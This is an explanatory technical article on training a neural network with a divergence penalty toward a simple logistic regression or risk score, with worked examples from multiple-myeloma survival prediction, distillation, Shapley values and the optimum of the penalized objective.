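# Training a neural network to agree with a simpler, interpretable model

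## The two models and what transparency can mean

A neural network is a flexible statistical model that learns from examples how to turn measurements into predictions. It can pick up patterns that simpler models miss, but even its developers usually cannot follow how it reaches a given prediction. Anyone with a calculator can reproduce the output of a logistic regression on two measurements, but that model may leave much of the available information unused. One way to try to combine the two is to train the network with an added penalty that grows as its predictions move away from those of the logistic regression, in the hope that the network stays accurate and becomes easier to follow.

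The simple model is the auxiliary model, g, and the network trained to agree with it is the aligned network, h. h is trained with an added alignment penalty, which is multiplied by the penalty strength, α. When α = 0, h trains as usual. "Alignment" here means agreement between the two models' predictions, not whether an AI system shares human values. Rachidi, Bozorgpanah and colleagues (2026) used the method to predict survival with a blood cancer in *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data*, and the invented examples below involve similar predictions.

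### A formula and a network

Suppose a doctor wants the probability that a patient will die within five years, and has the patient's age and the blood level of an enzyme, lactate dehydrogenase (LDH). Let x₁ be the number of decades by which the age exceeds 70, and x₂ the number of hundreds of units by which the LDH level exceeds 200. A logistic regression first forms a weighted sum and then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

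s = −0.2 + 0.5·x₁ + 0.8·x₂

g(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

For an 80-year-old with an LDH level of 250, x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.5. The sum is −0.2 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.7, and the predicted probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.7)), or about 0.67.

The sum s is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 0.8, the example in UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression?*, gives odds of 4. Our patient's odds are about 0.67/0.33, or 2, and the logarithm of 2 is about 0.7. Each further decade of age adds 0.5 to s and so multiplies the odds by e^0.5, roughly 1.65, whatever the LDH level is. When people call the model readable, they mostly mean that a single number describes the effect of age for every patient.

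A modest neural network on seventeen features might have two hidden layers of 32 units each. Every unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function to the result, for instance replacing negative values with zero. The network has 1,665 adjustable numbers, counting weights and offsets. Nobody can comfortably trace its calculations by hand, and Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) make the same point in *Beyond Sparsity* about networks of only a few dozen units.

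The network is hard to understand only partly because of its size. The effect of age on its output also depends on which units are above zero for this patient, which depends on the other sixteen features, so no single number has the role that 0.5 has in the formula above. Doing all the arithmetic for one patient would give that patient's prediction but very little idea of the next patient's.

### Scoring a prediction, and scoring a disagreement

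Training adjusts a model's numbers to make some measure of error small. For yes-or-no outcomes the usual measure is the logistic loss. If the outcome y is 1 for a death and 0 for survival, a prediction h costs

−[ y·ln h + (1 − y)·ln(1 − h) ].

A prediction of 0.67 costs 0.40 if the patient dies and 1.10 if the patient survives. The loss climbs steeply for confident mistakes.

This measure is lowest on average when the predicted probability equals the true risk. If 70% of a large group of patients with identical features die, their true risk, p, is 0.7. Predicting 0.7 for all of them gives an average loss of 0.611, compared with 0.693 for predicting 0.5 and 0.765 for predicting 0.9. Training a network without a penalty therefore in effect trains it to estimate p.

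The excess over the best achievable loss has a name, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two yes-or-no probabilities p and h it is

D(p‖h) = p·ln(p/h) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − h)).

The divergence is zero only when the two probabilities agree. With p = 0.7, it is 0.082 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.154 for a prediction of 0.9, the same excesses as in the group of patients above. Both predictions miss by 0.2, but the divergence is nearly twice as large for the one that overshoots towards certainty. Swapping the arguments also changes the value, so D(0.9‖0.7) is 0.116 rather than 0.154. In the alignment penalty that Rachidi and colleagues use, the auxiliary model's prediction g(x) takes the place of p. The penalty therefore treats departures from g much as the logistic loss would if g were the true risk, which it generally isn't.

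Adding a second term to the loss in this way is a form of regularization. The textbook versions penalise a model's coefficients. *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models* (Okyere and Nyanney, 2026) compares several of them, including the ridge penalty, which is the sum of the squared coefficients times a strength λ. For our two-feature formula that sum is 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89, so at λ = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.089 to the loss. Ridge shrinks the coefficients towards zero, which makes the fit somewhat biased but less sensitive to chance variation in the sample, and this often improves predictions on new data. The alignment penalty instead pulls the network's predictions towards another model's predictions, without penalising the network's weights themselves.

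Two summary scores, accuracy and AUC, recur in this literature. Accuracy is the share of cases a model classifies correctly at a chosen cut-off, usually 0.5. It is meaningful only when compared with a baseline. For example, 417 of the 812 myeloma patients died within five years, so predicting death for everyone gives an accuracy of 0.514. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, needs no cut-off. Okyere and Nyanney define it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

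Suppose a model predicts risks of death of 0.67 and 0.40 for two patients who died, and 0.55 and 0.20 for two who survived. There are four ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived, and in three of them the patient who died has the higher prediction, so the AUC is 0.75. The accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 is 0.5. Halving all four predictions would change every stated risk but leave the AUC the same. A penalty that changes predicted probabilities can therefore make them substantially better or worse without changing the AUC.

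### Distillation and its reversal

Training one model on another's predictions is older than its use for transparency. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) called it distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, and they wanted to save computation. A large network, the teacher, produces a probability for every possible answer, and a small network, the student, learns to match these soft labels. On a standard set of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large network's soft labels, it made 74. Some of that gain came from techniques used only to train the teacher, such as shifting the images by a pixel or two. The student benefited even though it never saw a shifted image.

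A soft label can contain more information than a plain one. In *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cat picture. The plain label is "cat", while a teacher might assign 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit, so the student also learns what the picture resembles. They write the standard objective as the ordinary loss plus λ times the divergence D(teacher‖student), and describe the added term as regularization towards the teacher. This is the formula used for alignment, with λ in place of α. With only two outcomes, though, a soft label is a single number and there is only one wrong answer, so g can convey only a degree of confidence about each patient, such as 0.67 for one who died and 0.97 for another.

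Distillation normally trains a weaker model to match a stronger one. Alignment with an auxiliary model reverses this, using the simple model as the teacher of the flexible one. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (Yuan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) offers a partial precedent, in which weaker image classifiers taught stronger ones. On a task with 100 classes, training on soft labels from a network with 68.38% accuracy raised a stronger network's accuracy from 75.87% to 77.28%. A teacher stopped after a single pass through the data, with an accuracy of 15.48%, still improved its student by 2.27 percentage points.

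Such a teacher has little knowledge to transfer. Yuan and colleagues conclude that soft labels help largely because they regularize: they discourage extreme predictions, much as mixing every label with a little of every other class would. This gives some reason to think that a flexible network can learn from a weaker model without losing accuracy. But the experiments used neural networks as teachers and measured only accuracy, so they give no reason to think the network becomes more transparent. Because regularization can itself improve accuracy, a gain in accuracy from alignment would not, by itself, show that g had contributed anything specific.

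### Shapley values and feature rankings

People often use Shapley values to find out what a trained network relies on. These values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features and the payoff is the difference between one prediction and a baseline. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) set out SHAP, the version now in common use. Starting with no feature known, SHAP reveals the features one at a time and measures how far each one moves the expected prediction. The size of each step can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders.

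Two features can be revealed in only two orders. Suppose the average patient is 70 and has an LDH level of 200, and a hidden feature takes its average value (one of the approximations that Lundberg and Lee discuss). The formula for g then predicts 0.450 when both features are hidden, 0.574 when only the age of 80 is known, 0.550 when only the LDH level of 250 is known, and 0.668 when both are known.

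| Order of revealing | Step due to age | Step due to LDH |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then LDH | 0.124 | 0.094 |
| LDH, then age | 0.118 | 0.100 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.121 | 0.097 |

The two shares add up to 0.218, the full difference between 0.450 and 0.668. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that split a prediction into a sum of feature effects, this is the only one with that property and two others they consider desirable. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) call the relevance of these properties to feature attribution debatable.

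On the log-odds scale the sum is linear, which simplifies the calculation. If the features are independent, each one's share is its coefficient times its distance from the average, so age contributes 0.5 and LDH 0.4 for this patient. To rank features over a whole dataset, analysts average the absolute sizes of these shares, so the ranking depends on the data as well as the model. If the dataset consists of this patient, a 60-year-old with an LDH level of 200 and a 70-year-old with a level of 150, the shares for age are 0.5, −0.5 and 0, and those for LDH are 0.4, 0 and −0.4. The mean absolute values are 0.33 for age and 0.27 for LDH. Age ranks first, even though LDH has the larger coefficient, because age varies more among these patients in the units chosen.

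### What "transparent" might mean

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word. For aligned networks, the word can mean at least three things, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

The most demanding form of transparency, which Lipton calls simulatability, requires that a person can work through the model by hand, from inputs to prediction, in reasonable time. The two-feature formula meets this requirement. But Lipton points out that a linear model with enough features can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Transparency also depends on the audience. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) write in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that logistic regression meets the usual criteria for transparency but may still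 need charts or other aids when the readers are not experts.

A weaker demand is fidelity, which requires a simple stand-in whose predictions nearly match the network's, so that people can reason about the stand-in. Wu and colleagues trained networks that small decision trees could mimic. With an alignment penalty, the natural stand-in is g. Fidelity doesn't make the network itself simpler. A network that stayed within 0.01 of g on every patient in a hospital's records would still have its 1,665 numbers, and it might behave differently on kinds of patients missing from those records. A network that matched g everywhere would be redundant, since it would compute g with more computation than necessary.

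The weakest demand, and probably the easiest to meet, is that the attributions point to the features an expert would expect. Rachidi and colleagues lean on this one when they report that age and LDH head the SHAP ranking. It is compatible with very different behaviour. Consider two models, with the predictions they give as age and LDH become known:

| What is known | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
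| Neither | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Age only | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| LDH only | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Model A raises the risk for each feature separately, while Model B raises it only when both are present. The Shapley values for both models are 0.2 for age and 0.2 for LDH, so a doctor who saw only these could not tell which model was in use, or what would happen to the prediction if the LDH level returned to normal. Wu and colleagues note more generally that a list of features is not enough to simulate a prediction.

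Ranking features by the absolute values of their attributions also discards the sign. Lipton describes a model of pneumonia deaths that gave patients with asthma a *lower* risk, because those in the training data had received more aggressive treatment. Doctors would expect asthma to matter, so a ranking could plausibly place it near the top without revealing that the model treated it as protective. A model can also be easy to follow but have implausible attributions, as with a logistic regression on postcode and shoe size that could be worked through by hand.

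Efforts at transparency can come after training or during it. Computing Shapley values or fitting a stand-in after training leaves the network unchanged. Lipton counts that as an advantage, since no accuracy is lost, but warns that such explanations can be plausible and misleading. A penalty during training changes the network itself. Wu and colleagues give the main argument for trying this. Deep networks often have many solutions of similar accuracy, so training might be steered to one that is easier to understand with little loss of accuracy. Where no such solution exists, the network becomes less accurate. *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020), which penalises a model for being hard for a particular user to predict, describes the trade-off as a curve. Setting the penalty to zero gives ordinary training with the lowest error, and strengthening it makes the model more explainable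 but increases the error.

A training penalty changes the network but does not by itself explain it. Someone still has to find out what the network does, usually with the same after-the-fact tools used on networks trained without the penalty. Rachidi and colleagues call their models "interpretable by design", but their evidence is a SHAP ranking computed after training.

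## Writing the penalty and working out what it asks of the network

### The objective

Take m patients with known outcomes. Patient i has features xᵢ and an outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a death within five years and 0 for survival. Take also n penalty points, z₁ to zₙ. These are sets of features too, but they need no outcomes, and they may or may not be the same patients. Rachidi and colleagues choose the weights of the network h to minimise

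(1/m)·Σᵢ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) + α·(1/n)·Σⱼ D(g(zⱼ)‖h(zⱼ)).

L is the logistic loss and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term is the mean loss on the outcomes, and the second is the alignment penalty multiplied by α. Rachidi and colleagues fit g beforehand and hold it fixed while the network trains.

With penalty strength α, one unit of disagreement adds as much to the training objective as α units of loss. Divergences between two moderate probabilities tend to be much smaller than logistic losses, and Rachidi and colleagues use the ratio between the two terms to justify strengths as high as 8.

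This objective was used to improve predictions before it was used for transparency. Kodialam, Boiarsky and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Contextual Clinical Prediction with Reverse Distillation*, trained networks on the insurance records of 121,593 American patients. They first trained each network to reproduce a logistic regression's predictions, then trained it further on a loss for the real outcomes plus α times a term pulling it towards the logistic regression. That term was −g·ln h − (1 − g)·ln(1 − h), which differs from D(g‖h) only by a quantity that doesn't depend on h. When they selected α for the further training by cross-validation, the best value was always zero, so the logistic regression helped only by giving the network a starting point.

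### One blended label per patient

Suppose the penalty points are the training patients themselves. For a single patient, the objective is then

L(h, y) + α·D(g‖h) = −y·ln h − (1 − y)·ln(1 − h) + α·[g·ln(g/h) + (1 − g)·ln((1 − g)/(1 − h))].

Each logarithm of a ratio splits into two, so that g·ln(g/h) becomes g·ln g − g·ln h. The parts without h add up to c = g·ln g + (1 − g)·ln(1 − g), which training cannot change. Collecting the rest gives

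−(y + αg)·ln h − (1 − y + α(1 − g))·ln(1 − h) + αc.

The two coefficients, y + αg and 1 − y + α(1 − g), add up to 1 + α. Dividing them by that total turns them into a soft label and its complement:

t = (y + αg)/(1 + α)

L(h, y) + α·D(g‖h) = (1 + α)·L(h, t) + αc.

The penalised objective is the ordinary logistic loss on a blended label, multiplied by 1 + α, plus a constant. Suppose a patient died (y = 1), with g = 0.4, h = 0.6 and α = 3. The loss on the original label is 0.511 and the penalty is 3 × 0.081 = 0.243, for a total of 0.754. The blended label is (1 + 1.2)/4 = 0.55. The loss on that label, multiplied by 1 + α = 4, is 2.773, and adding the constant αc = −2.019 gives 0.754 again.

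The blended label is the death rate we would get if we added α imaginary patients with the same features for each real patient, and a fraction g of them died. *CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same identity with the death rate among similar patients in place of g. *Bayesian Inference on Cox Regression Models Using Catalytic Prior Distributions* (Li and Huang, 2024) builds on catalytic priors, which also add imaginary patients generated by a simpler model.

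### The optimum is a weighted average

Now imagine a network flexible enough to give every combination of features its own prediction, and enough data to have many patients with each combination. Among the patients with features x, a fraction p(x) die, so their blended labels average

t̄ = (p + αg)/(1 + α).

The logistic loss is linear in the label, so the average loss for this group equals the loss on the average label, −t̄·ln h − (1 − t̄)·ln(1 − h). Its derivative with respect to h is (h − t̄)/(h(1 − h)), which is zero only at h = t̄. Therefore

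h = (p + αg)/(1 + α)

h − g = (p − g)/(1 + α).

The network's best prediction is a weighted average of the true risk p and the auxiliary model's prediction g, with g weighted α times as heavily as p. A stronger penalty narrows the gap between the best prediction and g but never closes it.

A patient might have a true risk of 0.8 while the auxiliary model predicts only 0.4, perhaps because something other than age and LDH worsens the prognosis. In the table, the extra logistic loss, D(p‖h), is the amount added by not predicting the true risk.

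| α | h | h − g | Extra logistic loss | Disagreement D(g‖h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.382 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.092 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.193 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.266 | 0.004 |

At α = 3 the prediction sits exactly on the usual cut-off of 0.5, and any stronger penalty changes it from death to survival, although four in five such patients die. The prediction flips at α = (p − 0.5)/(0.5 − g) if p and g lie on opposite sides of 0.5, and never flips if they lie on the same side. Most of the disagreement disappears between α = 0 and α = 1. Rachidi and colleagues saw the same pattern in their test data, where both the loss and the penalty changed most over that interval.

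According to the gap formula, the penalty shrinks every patient's gap by the same factor, which limits how simple the network can become. If the true risk departs from g in a complicated way that depends on fifteen other blood measurements, the aligned network at α = 8 departs from g in the same way, at a ninth of the size. A user may be happy to ignore departures that small, but they are no easier to explain. In this idealised setting, one can also get exactly the same h without the penalty, by training an ordinary network to estimate p and then averaging its predictions with those of g, with weights 1 and α.

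Averaging probabilities also makes the effect of age on the network's log-odds vary between patients, even when that effect is constant in both p and g. Suppose a decade of age adds exactly 0.5 to the log-odds of both p and g, and another risk factor adds 2 to the log-odds of p alone. Among patients with that risk factor, at α = 1, a decade adds about 0.43 to the log-odds of h when g is 0.5, and about 0.48 when g is 0.88.

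Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, prove the weighted-average result more generally, for any number of outcomes and for a family of loss functions that includes squared error, as long as the penalty has the same form as the loss. When a company retrains a model on new data, many individual predictions often change for no good reason, which they call churn. They used the old model as g to prevent this. In one set of experiments, they trained a network on 1,000 examples and a replacement on 2,000, repeating this 100 times for each dataset. On a census dataset, retraining from scratch changed 6.3% of the predicted classes, while training on blended labels changed 4.4% with no loss of accuracy. This is decent evidence that the penalty reduces disagreement in real networks, although their g was itself a network and not a two-feature formula.

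Their paper also explains why a variant fails if it follows g only for patients whose outcome g predicted correctly and uses the plain label for the others. An earlier method, the anchor loss, does roughly that. Suppose g predicts 0.7, the true risk, for a group in which 70% die. With full weight on g where it was right, the patients who died get the label 0.7 and those who survived get 0, so the average label is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The network would then learn to predict survival for a group in which most patients die. The ordinary penalty avoids this because when g = p, the weighted average is p at every α.

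### What the idealisation leaves out

Real datasets rarely contain two patients with the same seventeen measurements, so the network has to infer each patient's risk from the outcomes of similar patients, and its estimate of p contains errors. The blended labels reduce these errors. At α = 3 and g = 0.4, a patient who dies has the label 0.55 and one who survives has 0.30, so a single chance outcome moves the label by 0.25 instead of 1. The true differences between p and g shrink by the same factor, so whether the network predicts better or worse depends on how good g is.

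Training may also stop short of the optimum. Kodialam and colleagues prove that their type of network can, in the limit of very large size, exactly reproduce a logistic regression of the kind they used. But they note that training may not find the right weights, because the objective is non-convex and so can have many separate low points as the weights vary. They also trained a network on the logistic regression's predictions alone, which corresponds to an infinite α, for which the formula gives h = g. On new patients, the rank correlation between the two models' log-odds was 0.897, compared with 1 for perfect agreement. That is close, but the models could still differ quite a lot on individual patients.

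The factor 1 + α multiplies the whole loss but not any other penalty in the objective, so an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights becomes relatively weaker as α grows. With the simplest training algorithms, it also enlarges every step, by a factor of nine at α = 8. Rachidi and colleagues tuned their network's settings at α = 0 and used them throughout. Some of the change between an unpenalised network and a strongly aligned one could therefore come from training settings that no longer suit the objective, rather than from g.

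Class weights also change the optimum. When deaths are rare, developers often multiply the loss for each death by a constant, and Kodialam and colleagues used the ratio of survivors to deaths. In one of their tasks, 1.8% of patients died, which makes the constant about 55. If the same weight applies to the penalty, the network's target becomes the weighted average with its log-odds raised by ln 55, or about 4. A risk of 0.018 becomes a prediction of 0.5. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUC is unaffected, but comparing h directly with g will show a large disagreement unrelated to other features.

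### Other ways to measure the distance

Nothing forces the choice of D(g‖h). Three natural alternatives are D(h‖g), which swaps the arguments, the squared difference in probabilities, (h − g)², and the squared difference in log-odds. For the last of these, write s(h) for ln(h/(1 − h)). Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives a condition for the best h in each case:

| Distance | Condition for the best h |
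|---|---|
| D(g‖h) | h = (p + αg)/(1 + α) |
| D(h‖g) | s(h) = s(g) + (p − h)/(α·h(1 − h)) |
| (h − g)² | h = p − 2α·h(1 − h)·(h − g) |
| (s(h) − s(g))² | s(h) = s(g) + (p − h)/(2α) |

Only the condition for D(g‖h) gives h directly. In the others, h appears on both sides, so a computer has to search for the value that satisfies the equation. The table below gives the values of h at α = 3 for the patient above and two more extreme ones.

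| Distance | p = 0.8, g = 0.4 | p = 0.3, g = 0.01 | p = 0.01, g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D(g‖h) | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.228 |
| D(h‖g) | 0.499 | 0.052 | 0.222 |
| Squared, probabilities | 0.561 | 0.168 | 0.125 |
| Squared, log-odds | 0.415 | 0.010 | 0.290 |

The same α has different effects with different distances, so a fair comparison has to look at which patients' predictions each distance keeps closest to g.

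D(g‖h) grows without limit as the network's prediction h approaches 0 or 1 while g stays fixed between them. If g is 0.3, a prediction of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.78. If g is 0.01, a prediction of 0.3 gives only 0.31. Swapping the arguments swaps these two penalties, so D(h‖g) is largest when the network predicts a substantial risk for a patient whose risk is very low according to g. *E²-OPSD* (2026), which concerns language models, describes the same two asymmetries. D(h‖g) seems the wrong choice for a hospital that wants the network to catch high-risk patients whom the simple formula misses, because it penalizes those corrections most.

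For the patient with g = 0.4, though, the two directions give nearly identical predictions. This fits the result in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) that the two become equivalent as the teacher's probabilities approach an even split. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) points out that both directions have their minimum at an exact match, so the asymmetry matters only when the student can't reach it. In ordinary distillation, the student is often too small to match its teacher. An aligned network is usually large enough to match g, but fitting the real outcomes keeps it from doing so.

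Experiments on language models favour D(g‖h). In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a student with 546 million adjustable numbers learned from a teacher with 1.82 billion. The student's average loss on real text was 2.42 with the teacher's distribution as the first argument and 2.70 with the order reversed. I would not rely on this result for medical risks. A language model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of possible next words, and the reversed divergence lets a student concentrate on a few of them, but a prediction with two outcomes has only one number to match.

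Squared error on probabilities treats a move from 0.01 to 0.06 the same as one from 0.50 to 0.55. It never exceeds 1, so the penalty stays small even when the network is far more certain than g, as the last column of the table shows. With a logistic loss, it has little effect on predictions near 0 or 1, because the factor h(1 − h) is small there. With a squared-error loss, it gives the plain weighted average again. *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* uses that second pairing for linear regression, but the model has to match only some multiple of the user's signal, and the multiple is learned in training.

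Squared error on log-odds is strictest where the probabilities are extreme. Since p − h always lies between −1 and 1, the condition for the best h implies that the log-odds of h can never differ from those of g by more than 1/(2α). At α = 1, that limits the ratio of the two models' odds to e^0.5, or about 1.65, for every patient, however wrong g may be. This guarantee is attractive to someone who wants to use g as a stand-in for the network, and it applies on the scale on which g is linear. The drawback is that for a patient with p = 0.3 and g = 0.01, the network predicts about 0.01, which reflects almost nothing of what it has learned.

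Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, tested the matching of logits, the many-class counterpart of log-odds, on images with 100 classes. A small network trained on plain labels had an accuracy of 72.68%. Matching a larger network's probabilities by the divergence raised this to 72.90%, and matching its logits raised it to 75.54%. The divergence gives much of the same gain if both models' logits are first divided by a large constant, called the temperature. Hinton and colleagues had already shown that the two methods are in effect the same at high temperatures. But when the training data contained wrong labels, Kim and colleagues found that close logit matching did worse than the divergence. Close copying helps when the model being copied is more accurate than the network, but a two-feature formula will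 be confidently wrong about some patients, and the log-odds penalty makes the network copy those mistakes most closely.

### Penalty points without outcomes

The alignment penalty doesn't use y, so it can be computed on patients whose outcomes nobody has recorded yet, or on invented patients. Distillation has long used unlabelled data too. For example, *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013) describes training a small model purely on unlabelled data that a larger model has scored.

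With different points in the two sums, the blended label no longer exists, since there is no single patient who has both an outcome and a penalty. The weighted average survives with a change. Let k(x) be the density of penalty points near x divided by the density of training patients there. The network's best prediction becomes

h = (p + α·k·g)/(1 + α·k),

so the effective penalty strength varies from place to place. For the patient with p = 0.8 and g = 0.4, α = 1 normally gives 0.6. If patients like this one are three times as common among the penalty points as in the training data, the prediction drops to 0.5. A hospital that added records from a younger population would, without touching α, hold the network closer to g for young patients and loosen it for old ones.

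Where there are penalty points but no training patients, only the penalty affects the prediction, so the best prediction is g itself. Extra points can therefore extend the agreement with g to kinds of patients missing from the records, which is probably the best reason to use them. One easy way to make them is to shuffle each measurement separately among the patients, which produces many combinations that aren't in the data. Because g depends only on age and LDH, the penalty at these points also discourages the network from responding to the other sixteen measurements in regions where there is no evidence about their effects.

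Many of the patients that shuffling invents could not exist, such as one whose total blood protein is lower than the albumin that forms part of it. A network of limited size may use some of its flexibility to match g on these patients and do worse on real ones as a result. Agreement on shuffled points also makes g a better description of the network, but it does not make g's predictions for those points any more accurate.

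### One training step

Training repeats a short step many times, each on a small batch of patients:

```
given: patients x with outcomes y, penalty points z,
       fixed auxiliary model g, penalty strength alpha

h_x     = network(x)
loss    = mean( -y*log(h_x) - (1-y)*log(1-h_x) )

h_z     = network(z)
g_z     = g(z)
penalty = mean( g_z*log(g_z/h_z) + (1-g_z)*log((1-g_z)/(1-h_z)) )

total   = loss + alpha*penalty
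adjust the network's weights slightly to lower total
```

When z and x are the same patients, an ordinary logistic loss on t = (y + αg)/(1 + α) can replace everything between the first line and the last. Most deep-learning software accepts fractional labels. Software that requires yes-or-no labels also works if each patient is entered three times, once with the real outcome and weight 1, once as a death with weight αg, and once as a survival with weight α(1 − g).

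For a single patient, the step pushes the network's log-odds in proportion to (y − h) + α(g − h). In the earlier example of patients with p = 0.8 and g = 0.4, if α = 3 and the current prediction is 0.5, each patient who died pushes the log-odds up by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and each survivor pushes them down by 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. There are four deaths for every survivor, so the pushes cancel and the prediction stays at 0.5, which is the weighted average.

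### Capping the disagreement instead

A penalty sets a price on disagreement and leaves the amount to be discovered. Someone who knows how much disagreement is tolerable may prefer to set the amount directly:

minimise the mean loss, subject to mean D(g‖h) ≤ ε.

For the idealised network, the two forms are equivalent. Both the loss and the disagreement are convex in h, so the average of two sets of predictions never scores worse than the average of their scores. Jiang and colleagues use this convexity to show that every cap ε corresponds to some penalty weight α, and that the best h under the cap is again λp + (1 − λ)g, with λ = 1/(1 + α). If the unpenalised network already meets the cap, α = 0.

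They also give a bound that translates a cap into a penalty strength. For two outcomes it reduces to

λ ≤ √( ε / (2 × mean of (p − g)²) ).

If every patient had p = 0.8 and g = 0.4, a cap of 0.02 on the disagreement would require λ ≤ 0.25, and so α ≥ 3. The table for that patient gives a disagreement of 0.020 at α = 3, so the bound is almost exact in this case. In practice p is unknown, and one would have to use an unpenalised network's estimate of it. That estimate tends to exaggerate the differences from g, and therefore the α required.

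*Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* treats the two forms as interchangeable for models in general. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, disputes this for networks, and I think it is right. Because a network's objective is non-convex in its weights, some solutions of the capped problem may not minimise the penalised objective at any α. Suppose training could produce only three networks:

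| Network | Mean loss | Mean disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.60 | 0 |

With disagreement capped at 0.05, B is the best choice. But A has the lowest penalised total when α is below 1, and C has the lowest when α is above 1, so no penalty strength selects B. As α rises past 1, the disagreement jumps from 0.10 to 0.

Averaging A's and C's predictions avoids this problem. By convexity, the average has a loss of at most 0.55 and a disagreement of at most 0.05, so it meets the cap and beats B. Jiang and colleagues' full procedure trains a network at each of several values of λ and then finds the best combination. The user then has to understand several networks instead of one, which is a drawback if the aim was transparency. In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues kept only the network that disagreed least with the old model among those at least as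 accurate as a network retrained from scratch.

Both forms control only the average disagreement. A cap of 0.02 would allow a network to match g exactly for 98 of every 100 patients and predict 0.93 for the other two, for whom g predicts 0.4. A user who relies on g to anticipate the network's output for a particular patient needs a limit on the largest disagreement, and has to check it patient by patient.

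## Choosing the auxiliary model and the strength, and what happens to accuracy

The formulas for the aligned network take g and α as given, but in practice someone has to choose both, and one choice affects the other. A network can follow an accurate g closely and lose little accuracy, while a poor g reduces accuracy even at moderate strengths.

### Candidates for g

Any model that outputs a probability can serve as g. Rachidi and colleagues used a logistic regression on two features. They tried all 153 pairs of the eighteen features in their data and kept the pair with the lowest validation loss. Several pairs probably score about equally well, so another sample of patients could have produced a different g. Using features that doctors choose or that earlier studies identified avoids this instability. A third or fourth feature would usually bring g closer to the true risk, but it would give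 the reader more to keep in mind.

A small decision tree sorts patients by a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the LDH level exceeds 250, and predicts the death rate among training patients with the same answers. Each branch ends in a probability, so readers don't have to calculate anything. But predictions jump at the thresholds, so a tree might give 0.45 to a patient with an LDH level of 249 and 0.70 to one with 251. The network then has to reproduce or smooth over a step that has no medical meaning. Small branches can also give extreme predictions. If all three patients in a branch died, the tree predicts 1, and the penalty pulls the network towards certainty. Adding half an imaginary death and half an imaginary survival to the branch lowers that prediction to 3.5/4, or 0.875.

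Hospitals often already have a risk score. For myeloma it is the Revised International Staging System (R-ISS), which sorts patients into three stages using a few blood and genetic tests. Doctors know such scores, which their developers fitted to other patients. To get a probability from a stage, someone has to attach a death rate to it, which turns the score into a set of group averages. Among the 812 myeloma patients, whose records lacked the genetic tests, the five-year death rates for the three stages were 16.2%, 54.6% and 69.8%.

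Rachidi and colleagues built a second penalty from such averages, the squared difference between the network's prediction and the death rate in the patient's stage. Its main weakness is that g is the same number for nearly three quarters of the patients, the 595 in stage 2. The penalty also averages the differences within each stage before adding the stages together. A patient in stage 1 or stage 3 therefore counts more than five times as much as one in stage 2, so the same α gives quite different penalty strengths in different stages.

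### How readable is a log-odds coefficient?

People usually pick logistic regression as g because they think they can read its coefficients. Dervovic, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Log Odds*, dispute this with an example from lending. Two customers have predicted risks of 0.10 and 0.25, and a feature has a coefficient of 1.61, so one more unit of it multiplies the odds by five. The first customer's odds go from 0.111 to 0.556, which is a risk of 0.357. The second customer's odds go from 0.333 to 1.667, a risk of 0.625. The same coefficient adds 0.257 to one risk and 0.375 to the other, and it moves only the second customer past a cut-off of 0.5. (The paper gives 0.625 as the second customer's increase, when it is the new risk. The slip rather supports the point.)

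Their remedy is to replace the logistic curve with a straight line, clipped at 0 and 1:

g = 0.5 + s/5.2

The divisor minimizes the squared error between the line and the curve. With the earlier formula for s, each decade of age now adds 9.6 percentage points to the risk and each hundred units of LDH adds 15.4, for every patient whose prediction stays between 0 and 1. The 80-year-old with an LDH level of 250 now has a predicted risk of 0.63 instead of 0.67. On a range of credit datasets, Dervovic and colleagues found no large loss in AUC or in how well the probabilities matched actual default rates.

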